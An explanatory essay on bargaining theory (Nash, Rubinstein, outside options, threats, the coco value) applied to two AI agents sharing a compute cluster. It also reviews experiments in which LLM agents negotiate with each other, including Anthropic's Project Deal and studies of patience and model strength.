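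Harsanyi thought that sceptics exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. He argued that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on psychological traits shaped by genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws connect these to utility in everyone, one person can estimate what another would feel in a given position. The estimate may be badly wrong, especially across cultures, but a mistaken comparison is still meaningful. Harsanyi conceded that we might be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

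Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparisons, and uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest change a person can notice. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argues that if comparisons were impossible, rational ethics would have little or no content.

The practical question is narrower in bargaining, because the parties often both use money. Rachmilevitch points out that utilities can stand for willingness to pay, which puts them on one scale. If A values an hour at $1 and B at 50 cents, A can take all 24 hours and pay B $12. Both then gain $12, so B does better than at 12 hours each and A does no worse. This deal satisfies all four rules. But willingness to pay also reflects wealth, so a rich company may outbid a hospital for hours that the hospital needs more.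 The deal also requires a payment, which two programs sharing a cluster may have no authority to make.

Past deals do not reveal which rule the parties used. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, asked what an observer could learn from divisions of money without seeing anyone's utilities. If the disagreement point is always the same and treats the parties alike, any set of deals that fits the Nash solution also fits the egalitarian and utilitarian ones. Deals fit these solutions exactly when the parties' amounts rise and fall together. For example, two equally cautious people who always split money evenly might be maximising the product of their utilities, the sum, or the smaller of the two.

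### What if the parties misreport their utilities?

So far, the arbitrator has known everyone's utilities. If the parties report their own, each rule rewards a different lie. Under the utilitarian rule, a party gains by exaggerating how much it values an hour. B could go from no hours to 16 by saying that an hour is worth 2 to it. Under the egalitarian rule, a party gains by understating that value. If A said that an hour was worth only 1/2 to it, the arbitrator would give it 12 hours instead of 8 to equalise the reported gains. Neither lie works under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but B could hide its cap and get 12 hours instead of 9.6.

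None of these three lies works against Nash's rule in the cluster example, but parties can still gain by misreporting their attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, suppose each side declares its own utility function. If the Union declares itself neutral towards risk, a cautious candidate can raise the tariff from 1/3 to 1/2 by pretending to be neutral too. If the Union admits to being cautious, the same pretence raises the tariff from 1/2 to about 2/3. The candidate should therefore pretend to be neutral whatever the Union does, and the Union has the same incentive. When both pretend, the tariff is 1/2.

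In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved a more general result, which Kıbrıs describes. Under Nash's rule, each party's best strategy is to declare the least cautious utility function that fits its known ranking of outcomes. When the parties are dividing a single good, they end with equal shares, a division the arbitrator could have made without asking for their utility functions.

If the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer, neither has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. Joel Sobel and others found that, under a large class of two-party rules, parties who declare linear utilities in equilibrium get roughly what a competitive market would give them if each started with half of everything. The final division therefore still reflects their true preferences, although the arbitrator never learns them. The choice between, say, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky may also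 matter much less in practice than the axioms suggest, because strategic parties can undo the difference by misreporting their preferences.

### What does an AI system's reward scale mean?

Developers train some AI systems with a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. These numbers look like ready-made utilities, and Stastny and colleagues use them that way to define utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare functions. In their asymmetric concert game, Bach, at (4, 1), has the larger sum of rewards, and Stravinsky, at (2, 2), has the larger minimum. A fair coin toss between them gives expected rewards of (3, 1.5), which have the largest product.

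Multiplying the second player's rewards by 4 changes Bach to (4, 4) and Stravinsky to (2, 8), so Stravinsky now has the larger sum and Bach the larger minimum. The utilitarian and egalitarian choices therefore swap, although the second player's best strategy against any given opponent is unchanged. The coin toss is the only outcome that the same welfare function still selects.

Adding a constant to one player's rewards can also change which outcome is chosen, because these welfare functions use total rewards instead of gains over disagreement. If the second player got 2 extra points whatever happened, the rewards would be (4, 3) and (2, 4), and Bach would have the larger minimum. Designers can avoid this particular problem by subtracting what each player gets when the talks fail, as the bargaining solutions do.

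If a system maximises its expected reward, its reward function determines which gambles it will accept, just as Nash's utilities do for people. But we can't conclude from the numbers that a gain of 8 for one company's system matters more than a gain of 4 for another's. One developer may have chosen larger numbers because they made training more stable, or out of habit.

A developer could also choose the scale strategically. Stastny and colleagues assume that each player knows the other's true rewards. Without that assumption, a developer who expected to meet a utilitarian negotiator could publish a reward function with every number multiplied by 100. The utilitarian negotiator would then concede almost everything, even though the developer's system would behave as before and its owner would want the contract no more. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions remove the incentive to inflate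 the scale, but not the incentives to misstate attitudes to risk or what a system could use.

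## How do offers, delay and fallback options determine the split?

Nash's axioms leave out details of the negotiation, such as who makes the first offer and what each agent can do while the other refuses. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model that includes these details, in which two parties take turns making offers and lose time with every refusal. The model has a single credible outcome, which comes close to Nash's solution when offers follow each other quickly. It also helps explain why a fallback worth 6 to A can get it three extra hours in one negotiation and none in another.

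### Rubinstein's game

A proposes a division of the 24 hours. If B accepts, the game ends. If B refuses, B makes its own proposal one round later, and the agents keep alternating until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing. Each agent has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of a gain's value that remains if the gain comes one round later. With a factor of 0.9, ten hours agreed in the next round are worth as much as nine agreed now. Each agent knows the other's values and discount factor.

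Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, builds up to this game from shorter ones. If A makes a single offer and the talks then end, A can ask for all 24 hours, because B gains nothing by refusing. If B can make a counteroffer in a second and final round, B could ask for everything then. At a discount factor of 0.9, that prospect is worth 21.6 hours to B in the first round, so A has to offer 21.6 and keeps only 2.4. With three rounds, A keeps 21.84 hours, and with four it keeps 4.34. The advantage of having the last word fades as the rounds multiply, and A's share settles near 12.6 hours. (B's cap of 16 hours would change the figures for the short games but not where they settle.)

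Rubinstein's game has no last round to reason back from, and it has many Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. Suppose B always insists on 16 hours and A always gives in. This is a Nash equilibrium, but B's threat to refuse anything less is empty. If A offered 15 hours, B should accept, because getting 16 hours a round later is worth only 14.4 hours now. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each party's strategy to be optimal after every possible history of offers, including histories that would never occur if both parties followed their strategies.

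To find such an equilibrium, let x be the fraction of the hours that A keeps when A proposes, and let z be the fraction that B keeps when B proposes. A should offer B exactly what waiting is worth to B, because B would refuse anything less and A has no reason to give more. The same applies when B proposes. Writing d₁ and d₂ for the discount factors of A and B, we get two indifference conditions:

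1 − x = d₂z and 1 − z = d₁x.

Substituting for z gives x = 1 − d₂(1 − d₁x), and therefore

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

When both discount factors are 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, so A gets 12.63 hours and B gets 11.37. If B had proposed first, the shares would be reversed, so proposing first gains an agent about an hour and a quarter. An agent also gets more if it loses less by waiting.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reproduces a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Suppose both agents have discount factor d. Let M be the largest share a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest.

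1. By refusing, the other agent becomes the next proposer and gets at least m, which is worth dm now. That leaves at most 1 − dm for the current proposer, so M ≤ 1 − dm.
2. The other agent can't get more than dM by refusing, so it accepts any offer above dM. The current proposer can therefore secure 1 − dM, so m ≥ 1 − dM.
3. Together, these inequalities give M − m ≤ d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

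### Why the agents agree at once

In this equilibrium, B accepts A's first offer. Waiting for the next round would be worth 11.37 hours to B and 10.23 to A in today's terms, a total of 21.6, while agreeing now yields 24. A can therefore offer B 11.37 hours and keep the extra 2.4 hours that would be lost by waiting. The potential loss from delay determines the split even though the two agree immediately.

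This result assumes, among other things, that the agents know each other's values. Private information about those values is a leading explanation for real delays, but Binmore and colleagues show in their survey that fully informed, rational parties can also waste time. Suppose each refusal costs a party a fixed amount instead of a fraction of its gain. If the costs differ, the party with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the surplus. If the costs are equal and each is no more than a third of the surplus, some equilibria involve refused offers, and the delay need not disappear as the rounds become shorter. Binmore and colleagues therefore question the common claim that fully informed parties must reach an efficient deal when bargaining costs almost nothing.

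The smallest unit the parties can trade also affects the split. If they divide a dollar in whole cents and their common discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be a subgame-perfect outcome, because one more cent is worth the wait. In the cluster example, if the agents could trade only whole hours, a discount factor above 23/24 (about 0.96) would make every whole-hour division within B's cap possible. Binmore and colleagues think that people usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in the cost of a short delay, in which case Rubinstein's prediction still holds. That judgement may not apply to software that can make thousands of offers a minute over a resource that comes in large blocks.

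The split also depends on whether both parties can make offers. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, consider a version in which only one party may propose. If the parties lose by waiting, the proposer gets everything, however impatient it is, because the other party has no better offer to wait for. If they lose nothing by waiting, the proposer's advantage disappears, and any division can be an equilibrium, as can endless disagreement. In the disagreement equilibrium, both parties treat a more generous offer as a sign of weakness, so the proposer never makes one.

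### The Nash program

Nash thought that axioms and models of the negotiation complement each other. The Nash program is the search for strategic games whose equilibria match the axiomatic solutions. If a realistic game leads to Nash's solution, we have a reason to use the solution for negotiations of that kind.

The split in Rubinstein's game approaches Nash's solution as the time between offers shrinks. Suppose the discount factor of 0.9 applies to rounds that last an hour. If the agents could reply within a minute, the factor per round would be about 0.998 and A would get 12.01 of the 24 hours, so making the first offer would give it almost no advantage over Nash's equal split.

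This is not a coincidence of the cluster's numbers. Let A's equilibrium proposal give utilities (u₁, v₁) and B's give (u₂, v₂). With a common discount factor d, the indifference conditions are v₁ = dv₂ and u₂ = du₁. It follows that

u₁v₁ = u₁(dv₂) = (du₁)v₂ = u₂v₂.

The two proposals always have the same product of utilities. With a discount factor d of 0.9, they are about (12.63, 5.68) and (11.37, 6.32), and both products are about 71.8. As d approaches 1, the proposals move towards each other along the frontier from opposite sides of the point where the product is highest, so they can only meet at that point, which is Nash's solution.

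Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that the fear of a breakdown leads to Nash's solution, as impatience does. In their second model, the parties don't mind delay, but each refusal carries some chance of ending the talks for good. The outcome approaches Nash's solution as that chance shrinks. However, the utilities in this model describe attitudes to risk, as Nash intended, while those in the impatience model describe how the parties trade a larger gain against an earlier one. A risk-averse but patient agent could therefore do badly when the threat is breakdown and well when it is delay.

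Nash's own strategic argument starts from the game in which A and B write down their demands at the same time. Every exact division is an equilibrium of this game, so to choose among them Nash supposed that the parties are slightly unsure how much is available. Let A demand a hours and B demand b, and let p(a + b) be the probability that the demands fit, which falls as the total rises. A chooses a to maximise a × p(a + b), which requires p + ap′ = 0, where p′ is the slope of p. B's condition is p + bp′ = 0, so a = b. As the uncertainty vanishes, the demands approach 12 hours each. The argument doesn't remove the equilibria in which both agents demand far too much.

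Other games lead to other solutions. The economist Hervé Moulin designed one in 1984 that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The parties bid probabilities for the right to propose. If the other party refuses the winner's proposal, it can make a counterproposal, which takes effect with a probability equal to the winning bid. Otherwise neither party gets anything. In the cluster, if A wins with a bid of p, B can expect a payoff of 8p by refusing and proposing its own best outcome, so A must offer B 8p and keeps 24 − 16p. If B wins with the same bid, A gets 24p. Both parties are indifferent between winning and losing when p = 0.6. A then gets 14.4 hours and B gets 9.6, as the axioms require.

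Binmore and colleagues doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense. Their objection seems right for two agents that simply exchange offers, but someone designing a negotiation platform could choose Moulin's rules. The Nash program therefore shows which solution goes with which rules, not that one solution is best. The case for Nash's solution is that alternating offers and small risks of breakdown are common.

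### Three kinds of fallback

Nash's solution requires a disagreement point, but talks can fail in more than one way, and A could have a different fallback for each. The talks may drag on without a deal while A earns something from a small backup machine. An outside event may end them, such as the cluster's owner closing the talks and giving A a consolation allocation. Either party may also leave, and A might have a standing offer from another cluster that it can take only by doing so.

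Suppose the backup machine would give A a total of 6 hours if the dispute never ended, or the talks might break down and leave A with 6 hours. In either case, 6 is A's disagreement payoff, because it is what A gets if the agents fail to agree. Nash's rule then gives A 15 hours, its 6 plus half of the remaining 18, and B gets 9.

The offer from the other cluster works differently. If it is worth 6 hours, A would have to give up a deal worth 12 to take it. B knows that A won't do this and can ignore the threat, so the split stays at 12 hours each. If the offer is worth 14, A would rather leave than accept 12, so B has to match the offer but doesn't have to beat it. A therefore gets 14 hours and B gets 10, whereas a disagreement payoff of 14 would have given A 19 hours.

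| Value of A's fallback | A's hours if it is a disagreement payoff | A's hours if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 14 | 19 | 14 |

These figures assume very short rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, A would get 14.1 hours if it had an outside option of 14 and made the first offer.

Economists call the pattern in the last column the outside option principle. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested it in an experiment against the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the disagreement point, and found that the principle predicted the results better. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, derive a similar distinction from axioms. In their solution for larger groups, the payoffs some members could get by forming their own coalition limit the possible agreements, but are not subtracted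 from the agreed payoffs the way disagreement payoffs are.

When delay is costly and talks might also break down, the disagreement point lies between those that delay and breakdown would each give alone. If talks break down at rate λ and A discounts the future at rate r, a breakdown payoff of b enters Nash's formula as λb/(λ + r). For example, if both rates are 5% an hour, A's breakdown payoff of 6 hours counts as only 3, because A may have to wait a long time for it. If B is equally patient, A gets 13.5 hours.

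A fallback can also change over time. Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, studies workers whose income declines during a strike. Their disagreement payoff should be a weighted average of their strike pay and their outside option. A job elsewhere therefore affects the wage even when nobody would leave to take it, which the simple outside option principle rules out.

### When the outside option principle fails

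The principle depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, A can leave only after refusing an offer from B, so B always has a last chance to persuade A to stay. Shaked found that if A can leave immediately after B refuses A's offer, the game has several equilibria. B believes A's claim that an offer is final in some of these equilibria but not in others. Binmore and colleagues associate the standard rule with face-to-face bargaining and Shaked's with deals made quickly by telephone. Automated negotiations could follow either rule, so a small choice in the software could determine whether A benefits from its outside option.

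The outside option may also be another negotiation. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can approach either of two buyers in each round. Suppose that one buyer values the good at 10 and the other at 7, and that everyone is very patient. Bargaining with the higher-value buyer alone would give a price of 5. According to the principle, the chance to sell to the other buyer should raise the price to 7. It does if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier refusals, but if behaviour can depend on them, any price from 5 to 10 is possible.

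Prices are low when everyone expects the seller to return to whichever buyer has just refused, because the buyers then have little need to compete. Prices are high when, if the first buyer refused, the seller would spend several rounds in fruitless talks with the second. The first buyer pays more to avoid the wait, and the seller has reason to carry out the threat because returning to the first buyer early would lead to a worse deal.

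Abreu and Manea show that two conditions together restore the principle. A refusal must not greatly increase a buyer's chance of trading relative to the other buyer's, and the seller must never approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail. These conditions seem plausible in many markets, but an agent with several possible partners can't safely assume that the best of them guarantees it a price.

### Choosing what happens without a deal

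In many disputes, the parties partly control the disagreement point. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* describes two threats a union can make when its contract expires. It can strike, or it can keep working under the old terms while it bargains. Continuing to work is a weaker threat if inflation has eroded the old wage, and the appeal of a strike depends largely on what other work the members could find.

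In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each party first commits to a threat, a strategy it will follow if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains by Nash's original rule. Each party anticipates this division when choosing its threat. Any agreement on the frontier that is better for one party is worse for the other, so their interests in choosing threats are directly opposed. Nash proved that this game of choosing threats has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

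A party may gain from making a threat even if carrying it out would hurt that party. Suppose that without a deal, A can work quietly on a backup machine, which gives A a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of 2. A can also use the machine in a way that blocks B's work, which gives A 3 and B nothing. If A plans to work quietly, Nash's solution gives each party 12 hours. If A commits to blocking B, A gets 13.5 hours and B gets 10.5. A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat, but B would lose the equivalent of four hours, so B concedes more to avoid it.

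B might not believe the threat, because if the talks failed, A would be better off working quietly than carrying it out. Nash's model therefore assumes that the threats are binding. Binmore and colleagues stress that its conclusions mean little without this assumption.

Repeated interaction can also make threats credible. For example, two countries negotiating a trade treaty continue to set tariffs that affect each other. But Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, show that when the payoffs during disagreement come from a repeated game like this, alternating-offer bargaining can have many equilibria. Some include long delays, even though both parties are rational and fully informed.

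*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) narrows these possibilities by adding a small chance that each party is stubborn and follows a fixed strategy whatever happens. A rational party can then pretend to be stubborn. It demands the share that Nash's threat model gives it, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's threat while it waits. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, this strategy guarantees the party almost all of that share. The party has a reason to keep carrying out the threat, because stopping would reveal the pretence. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) concludes that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's two-stage model. The contracts are still necessary, because a party has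 to know what it will get if it concedes.

### The coco value

The threat model becomes simpler when the parties can pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

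| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if vendor 1 had the beach to itself. Vendor 2 would then make $80, so it would need compensation. If side payments are impossible, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for the beach, which gives them $420 and $140 on average, $120 less in total than the maximum.

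With side payments, each dollar one vendor gives up goes to the other, so both should gain equally over the disagreement point. If carrying out the threats would leave the vendors with t₁ and t₂, vendor 1 gets half of the largest possible total plus half of t₁ − t₂. Vendor 1 should therefore choose the threat that makes this difference as large as possible, and vendor 2 should choose the one that makes it as small as possible. Here, both threaten to go to the beach, which makes the difference $200. Vendor 1 gets $340 + $100 = $440, and vendor 2 gets $340 − $100 = $240. To reach this split, vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160.

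Kalai and Kalai call this the coco value, short for cooperative–competitive value. They write a game with payoff tables A and B as the sum of two games. In the cooperative game, both players receive (A + B)/2, so they want the same outcome. In the competitive game, they receive (A − B)/2 and (B − A)/2, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative game plus the value of the competitive game to that player. Computers can calculate it efficiently, but they generally can't do the same for ordinary equilibria.

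The main argument for the coco value is that rival theories lead to it. Kalai and Kalai (2013) point out in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide when two fully informed parties can make side payments. The value also follows from five axioms, one of which requires that a party never lose by having an extra strategy. This gives each party a reason to reveal its options to an arbitrator.

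A drawback of that axiom is that the coco value can reward a party for having a new strategy that is useful only for hurting the other party. In the blocking example, if the payoffs were in money and the largest total were 24, the ability to block B would raise A's value from 13 to 13.5. The coco value also requires binding agreements, side payments, and parties who care only about the expected amount of money, so it doesn't apply to agents that cannot pay each other.

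### When the parties dispute the status quo

Suppose the cluster used to offer 16 hours, with 12 going to A and 4 to B. That agreement has expired, and the cluster now offers 24 hours. A argues that they should split only the 8 new hours equally, which gives A 16 and B 8. B argues that without a new deal neither has a right to any hours, so each should get 12. Both agents are applying Nash's solution correctly, but their claims add up to 28 hours, 4 more than the cluster offers.

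For predicting the outcome, the right disagreement point is whatever would happen while the agents kept refusing each other's offers. A's baseline is correct if the old schedule stays in force during the talks, and B's is correct if the cluster stands idle. Many legislatures similarly keep last year's budget in force until they agree on a new one. Each deal then becomes the fallback for the next negotiation, which gives the parties a reason to fight over it beyond its immediate value.

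The agents could ask the cluster's owner which rule applies. If the owner hasn't decided, the agents have to bargain over the baseline as well as the hours, and they can't apply Nash's solution until they have a baseline for that negotiation too.

An arbitrator must also decide whether it is morally right to reward threats. A's threat to block B's work raised A's share from 12 hours to 13.5. The arbitrator may reasonably refuse to count the threat, because counting such threats encourages agents to acquire the means of harming each other. But if the arbitrator ignores them, A can expect more from direct bargaining than from arbitration, so it has no reason to accept arbitration unless somebody can stop it from making the threat.

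## What gives one side the better deal, and would AI agents have it?

Rubinstein's model gives A and B almost equal shares of the cluster if they are equally patient and reply equally fast. If they differ in either respect, one agent can get nearly everything. Under Nash's solution, attitudes to risk can also shift the split.

### Patience

Suppose an hour's delay costs A 1% of the value of a deal and costs B 10%. These percentages are the agents' discount rates. If a round lasts a small fraction t of an hour, A's discount factor is about 1 − 0.01t and B's is about 1 − 0.1t. In Rubinstein's formula, (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), the length of the round then cancels:

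A's share ≈ 0.1t/(0.01t + 0.1t) = 10/11.

A gets 21.8 hours and B gets 2.2. Making offers faster doesn't help B, because B still loses ten times as much as A does from each refusal.

The risk that talks collapse reduces this advantage. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, note that a discount rate can combine the cost of waiting with the risk of a breakdown. If talks break down at a rate of 10% an hour, A's rate becomes 11% and B's becomes 20%. A's share falls to 20/31, or 15.5 hours, because the risk gives both sides the same added reason to hurry.

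Patience seems to help people as well. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

### Speed of reply

Now let A and B have the same discount rate, r per minute, but let A take one minute to prepare a counteroffer while B takes ten. If B refuses an offer, it has to wait ten minutes before it can propose something better. If A refuses, it waits only one. Write x for A's share when A proposes and z for B's share when B proposes. The indifference conditions are approximately

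1 − x = (1 − 10r)z and 1 − z = (1 − r)x,

which give x = 10r/(11r − 10r²). When r is small, this is again about 10/11. Being ten times slower has the same effect as being ten times more impatient, and the two effects multiply. If A were ten times as patient as B but also ten times as slow, each would get half.

The speed result is harder to believe than the patience result. The formula gives the same 10/11 share to an agent that answers in one millisecond when the other needs ten, although neither loses anything noticeable by waiting. The faster agent also loses its guaranteed advantage if the smallest unit they can trade is worth more than what an agent loses by refusing an offer. Speed should matter more when the slow side takes days to answer, as with a company whose purchasing committee meets once a week.

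### Attitude to risk

Kıbrıs's cautious candidate country got a tariff of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and caution reduces A's share of the cluster's hours by the same proportion. Suppose A's utility from h hours is √h, while B is still neutral towards risk. Nash's solution maximises √h × (24 − h)/2, which requires 24 − h = 2h. A therefore gets eight hours, a third of the total, and B gets 16.

If A and B each get 12 hours, one more hour would raise A's utility by about 4% and B's by about 8%, so B is willing to run twice the risk of a breakdown to get it. If A gets eight hours and B gets 16, one more hour would raise either agent's utility by about 6%, so both are willing to run the same risk.

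This argument depends on a real risk that the talks will break down. If holding out would only delay a deal, caution need not hurt a patient agent.

### Which advantages would an AI agent have?

AI agents reply quickly and don't get tired. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that they can work for longer than people, and predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents outcompete people on speed or cost. An AI agent would therefore usually be faster than a person it bargained with, but it would have little advantage over another AI agent unless that agent's owner wanted to approve every offer.

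Such approval may weaken a side's bargaining position by slowing its replies. Liang and Xu observe that a round between LLM agents takes seconds, while human review and approval can determine how fast a real negotiation moves. Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user while negotiating, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. If reply speed matters as much as the formula implies, competition would push owners to supervise their agents less. Owners could avoid some of this pressure by approving a range of acceptable deals before the talks start.

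Patience is different because the owner bears the loss from delay. If A's owner needs results by noon, hours that A wins at one o'clock are worthless, no matter how long the agent could have kept talking. But an owner can tell an agent to bargain as if the owner were more patient than they are. Liang and Xu call the agent's instructed discount factor its strategic patience and the owner's actual loss from delay its economic patience.

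In the cluster example, B's owner loses 10% an hour but could instruct B to act as if it lost only 1%. If A believed the 1% figure, the agents would split the hours equally, and B would gain almost ten hours without any delay. If A didn't believe it, A would offer 2.2 hours, B would refuse, and B's owner would lose 10% an hour while the refusals continued. A has good reason to doubt B, since any owner can write the same instruction.

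An agent can also negotiate with many partners at once. If A would have to leave B to accept a rival offer, that offer helps A only if it is better than the deal A would otherwise get with B. But even small earnings from other deals would raise A's share if A could collect them while waiting for B to agree.

Each message also costs money to compute. This cost is trivial in a million-dollar contract, but it could matter in a small deal, such as when one agent in Anthropic's Project Deal offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. A fixed cost per refusal favours the side with the lower cost, so a cheap model could have an advantage over an expensive one in small deals if it bargained equally well.

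Training and instructions determine how an agent treats risk. A company that makes thousands of small purchases can sensibly tell its agents to be neutral towards risk, because its gains and losses will average out. Someone buying a house has less reason to do so. In both cases, an agent with a habit of agreeing may be more cautious than its owner wants. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that buyer agents with large budgets tended to accept a price once it was affordable, even though they were told to get the lowest price they could. The average discount was smaller at the largest budgets than at the smallest, by nearly 9% of the retail price. Part of that gap may exist because buyers with small budgets cannot afford higher prices.

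Tireless agents can also waste effort. Zhu and colleagues describe buyers that kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a final one, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. Weaker models with low budgets were especially likely to do this.

### What happens when agents are told how patient to be

Liang and Xu tested the effect of patience directly. In their experiment, a seller with a production cost of 30 per unit negotiated with a buyer who could resell each unit for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and each knew both sides' discount factors. The 9,840 negotiations covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

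The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in two of the main experiments, one between copies of the same model and one between top models from different companies.

| Discount factors | Theory | Copies of the same model | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | About 91% | 70.9% | 80.6% |
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | About 13% | 40.2% | 46.1% |

More patient agents got a larger share, as Rubinstein's formula predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. When one side was much more patient, all nine models settled closer to an equal split than the formula implies. An owner who relied on the formula would therefore overestimate the share a patient agent would get and underestimate an impatient agent's share.

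Among copies of the same model, the study's main factors explained only about 15% of the variation in how the surplus was split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and the models' capability for 8%. Capability mattered much more for the size of the surplus, where it accounted for 66% of the explained variation and patience for 7%.

Both sides in the experiment knew the discount factors, so it didn't test what happens when an agent can bluff about its patience. The results suggest that owners shouldn't always tell their agents to be as patient as possible. When Liang and Xu calculated payoffs using the owner's actual loss from delay, the best instruction depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

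### Stronger models against weaker ones

Other experiments, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, varied the quality of the agents instead. Anthropic gave each participating employee a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The project's 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel, without telling participants which version would lead to real exchanges.

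In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the mean price was about $20 and the median was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

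The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. If people can't tell that their negotiator is weak, they have little reason to replace it.

Telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices their owners had set in the interviews. Anthropic tested instructions again in Project Swap, its book exchange across six offices, by re-running each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions, though 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better than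 others.

Zhu and colleagues studied larger purchases, including cars and homes, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than a strong buyer did. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reported the buyers' loss as about 2% and the weak sellers' loss as up to 14% of their profit.

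The 14% is a fall in the average price. The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage, because the seller's costs stay the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and its price falls from $100 to $86, the profit drops by 70%, from $20 to $6. The average price in the comparison was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive properties influenced these percentages far more than phones or cars did.

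GPT-3.5 was an old model even in 2025, and the gap between two current models could be smaller. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) extended this work to newer models and simpler bargaining games, and found that stronger agents still exploited weaker ones. But the better model doesn't always get the better deal. In Liang and Xu's study, GPT-5.2 got a larger share than the smaller GPT-5-mini would have got in the same role, but Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to top models from OpenAI and Google. A buyer choosing an agent would need to know how it bargains as a buyer, because a high general ranking could be misleading.

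None of these comparisons between models tests the effects of patience, speed or risk attitude that the theory predicts. In Project Deal, for example, the software called on agents in random order, so a faster model could not reply sooner. The models differed in skill, which Nash and Rubinstein left out by assuming both parties bargain perfectly. But skill and patience may be hard to separate in practice. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got more from GPT-5-mini partly by holding out longer, although its instructions gave it no extra patience.

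### A better share or a better chance of a deal

An owner cares about both the terms of a deal and the chance of getting one. If A had a 70% chance of getting 16 hours or a 95% chance of getting 12, the smaller demand would be slightly better on average, at 11.4 hours against 11.2. A study of completed deals alone would make the larger demand seem a third better.

The price comparison by Zhu and colleagues covers only 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal, so it measures how the agents divided the gains and not how often they agreed. Their wider results show that making more profit per deal can conflict with closing more deals. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per deal but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two better and earned about 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

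In Project Deal, the evidence that Opus agents got better prices is stronger than the evidence that they were more likely to sell an item. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with Opus did complete about two more deals each, which could mean that Opus was better at finding trades as well as haggling. As Anthropic acknowledges, the price comparison may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus also found better opportunities.

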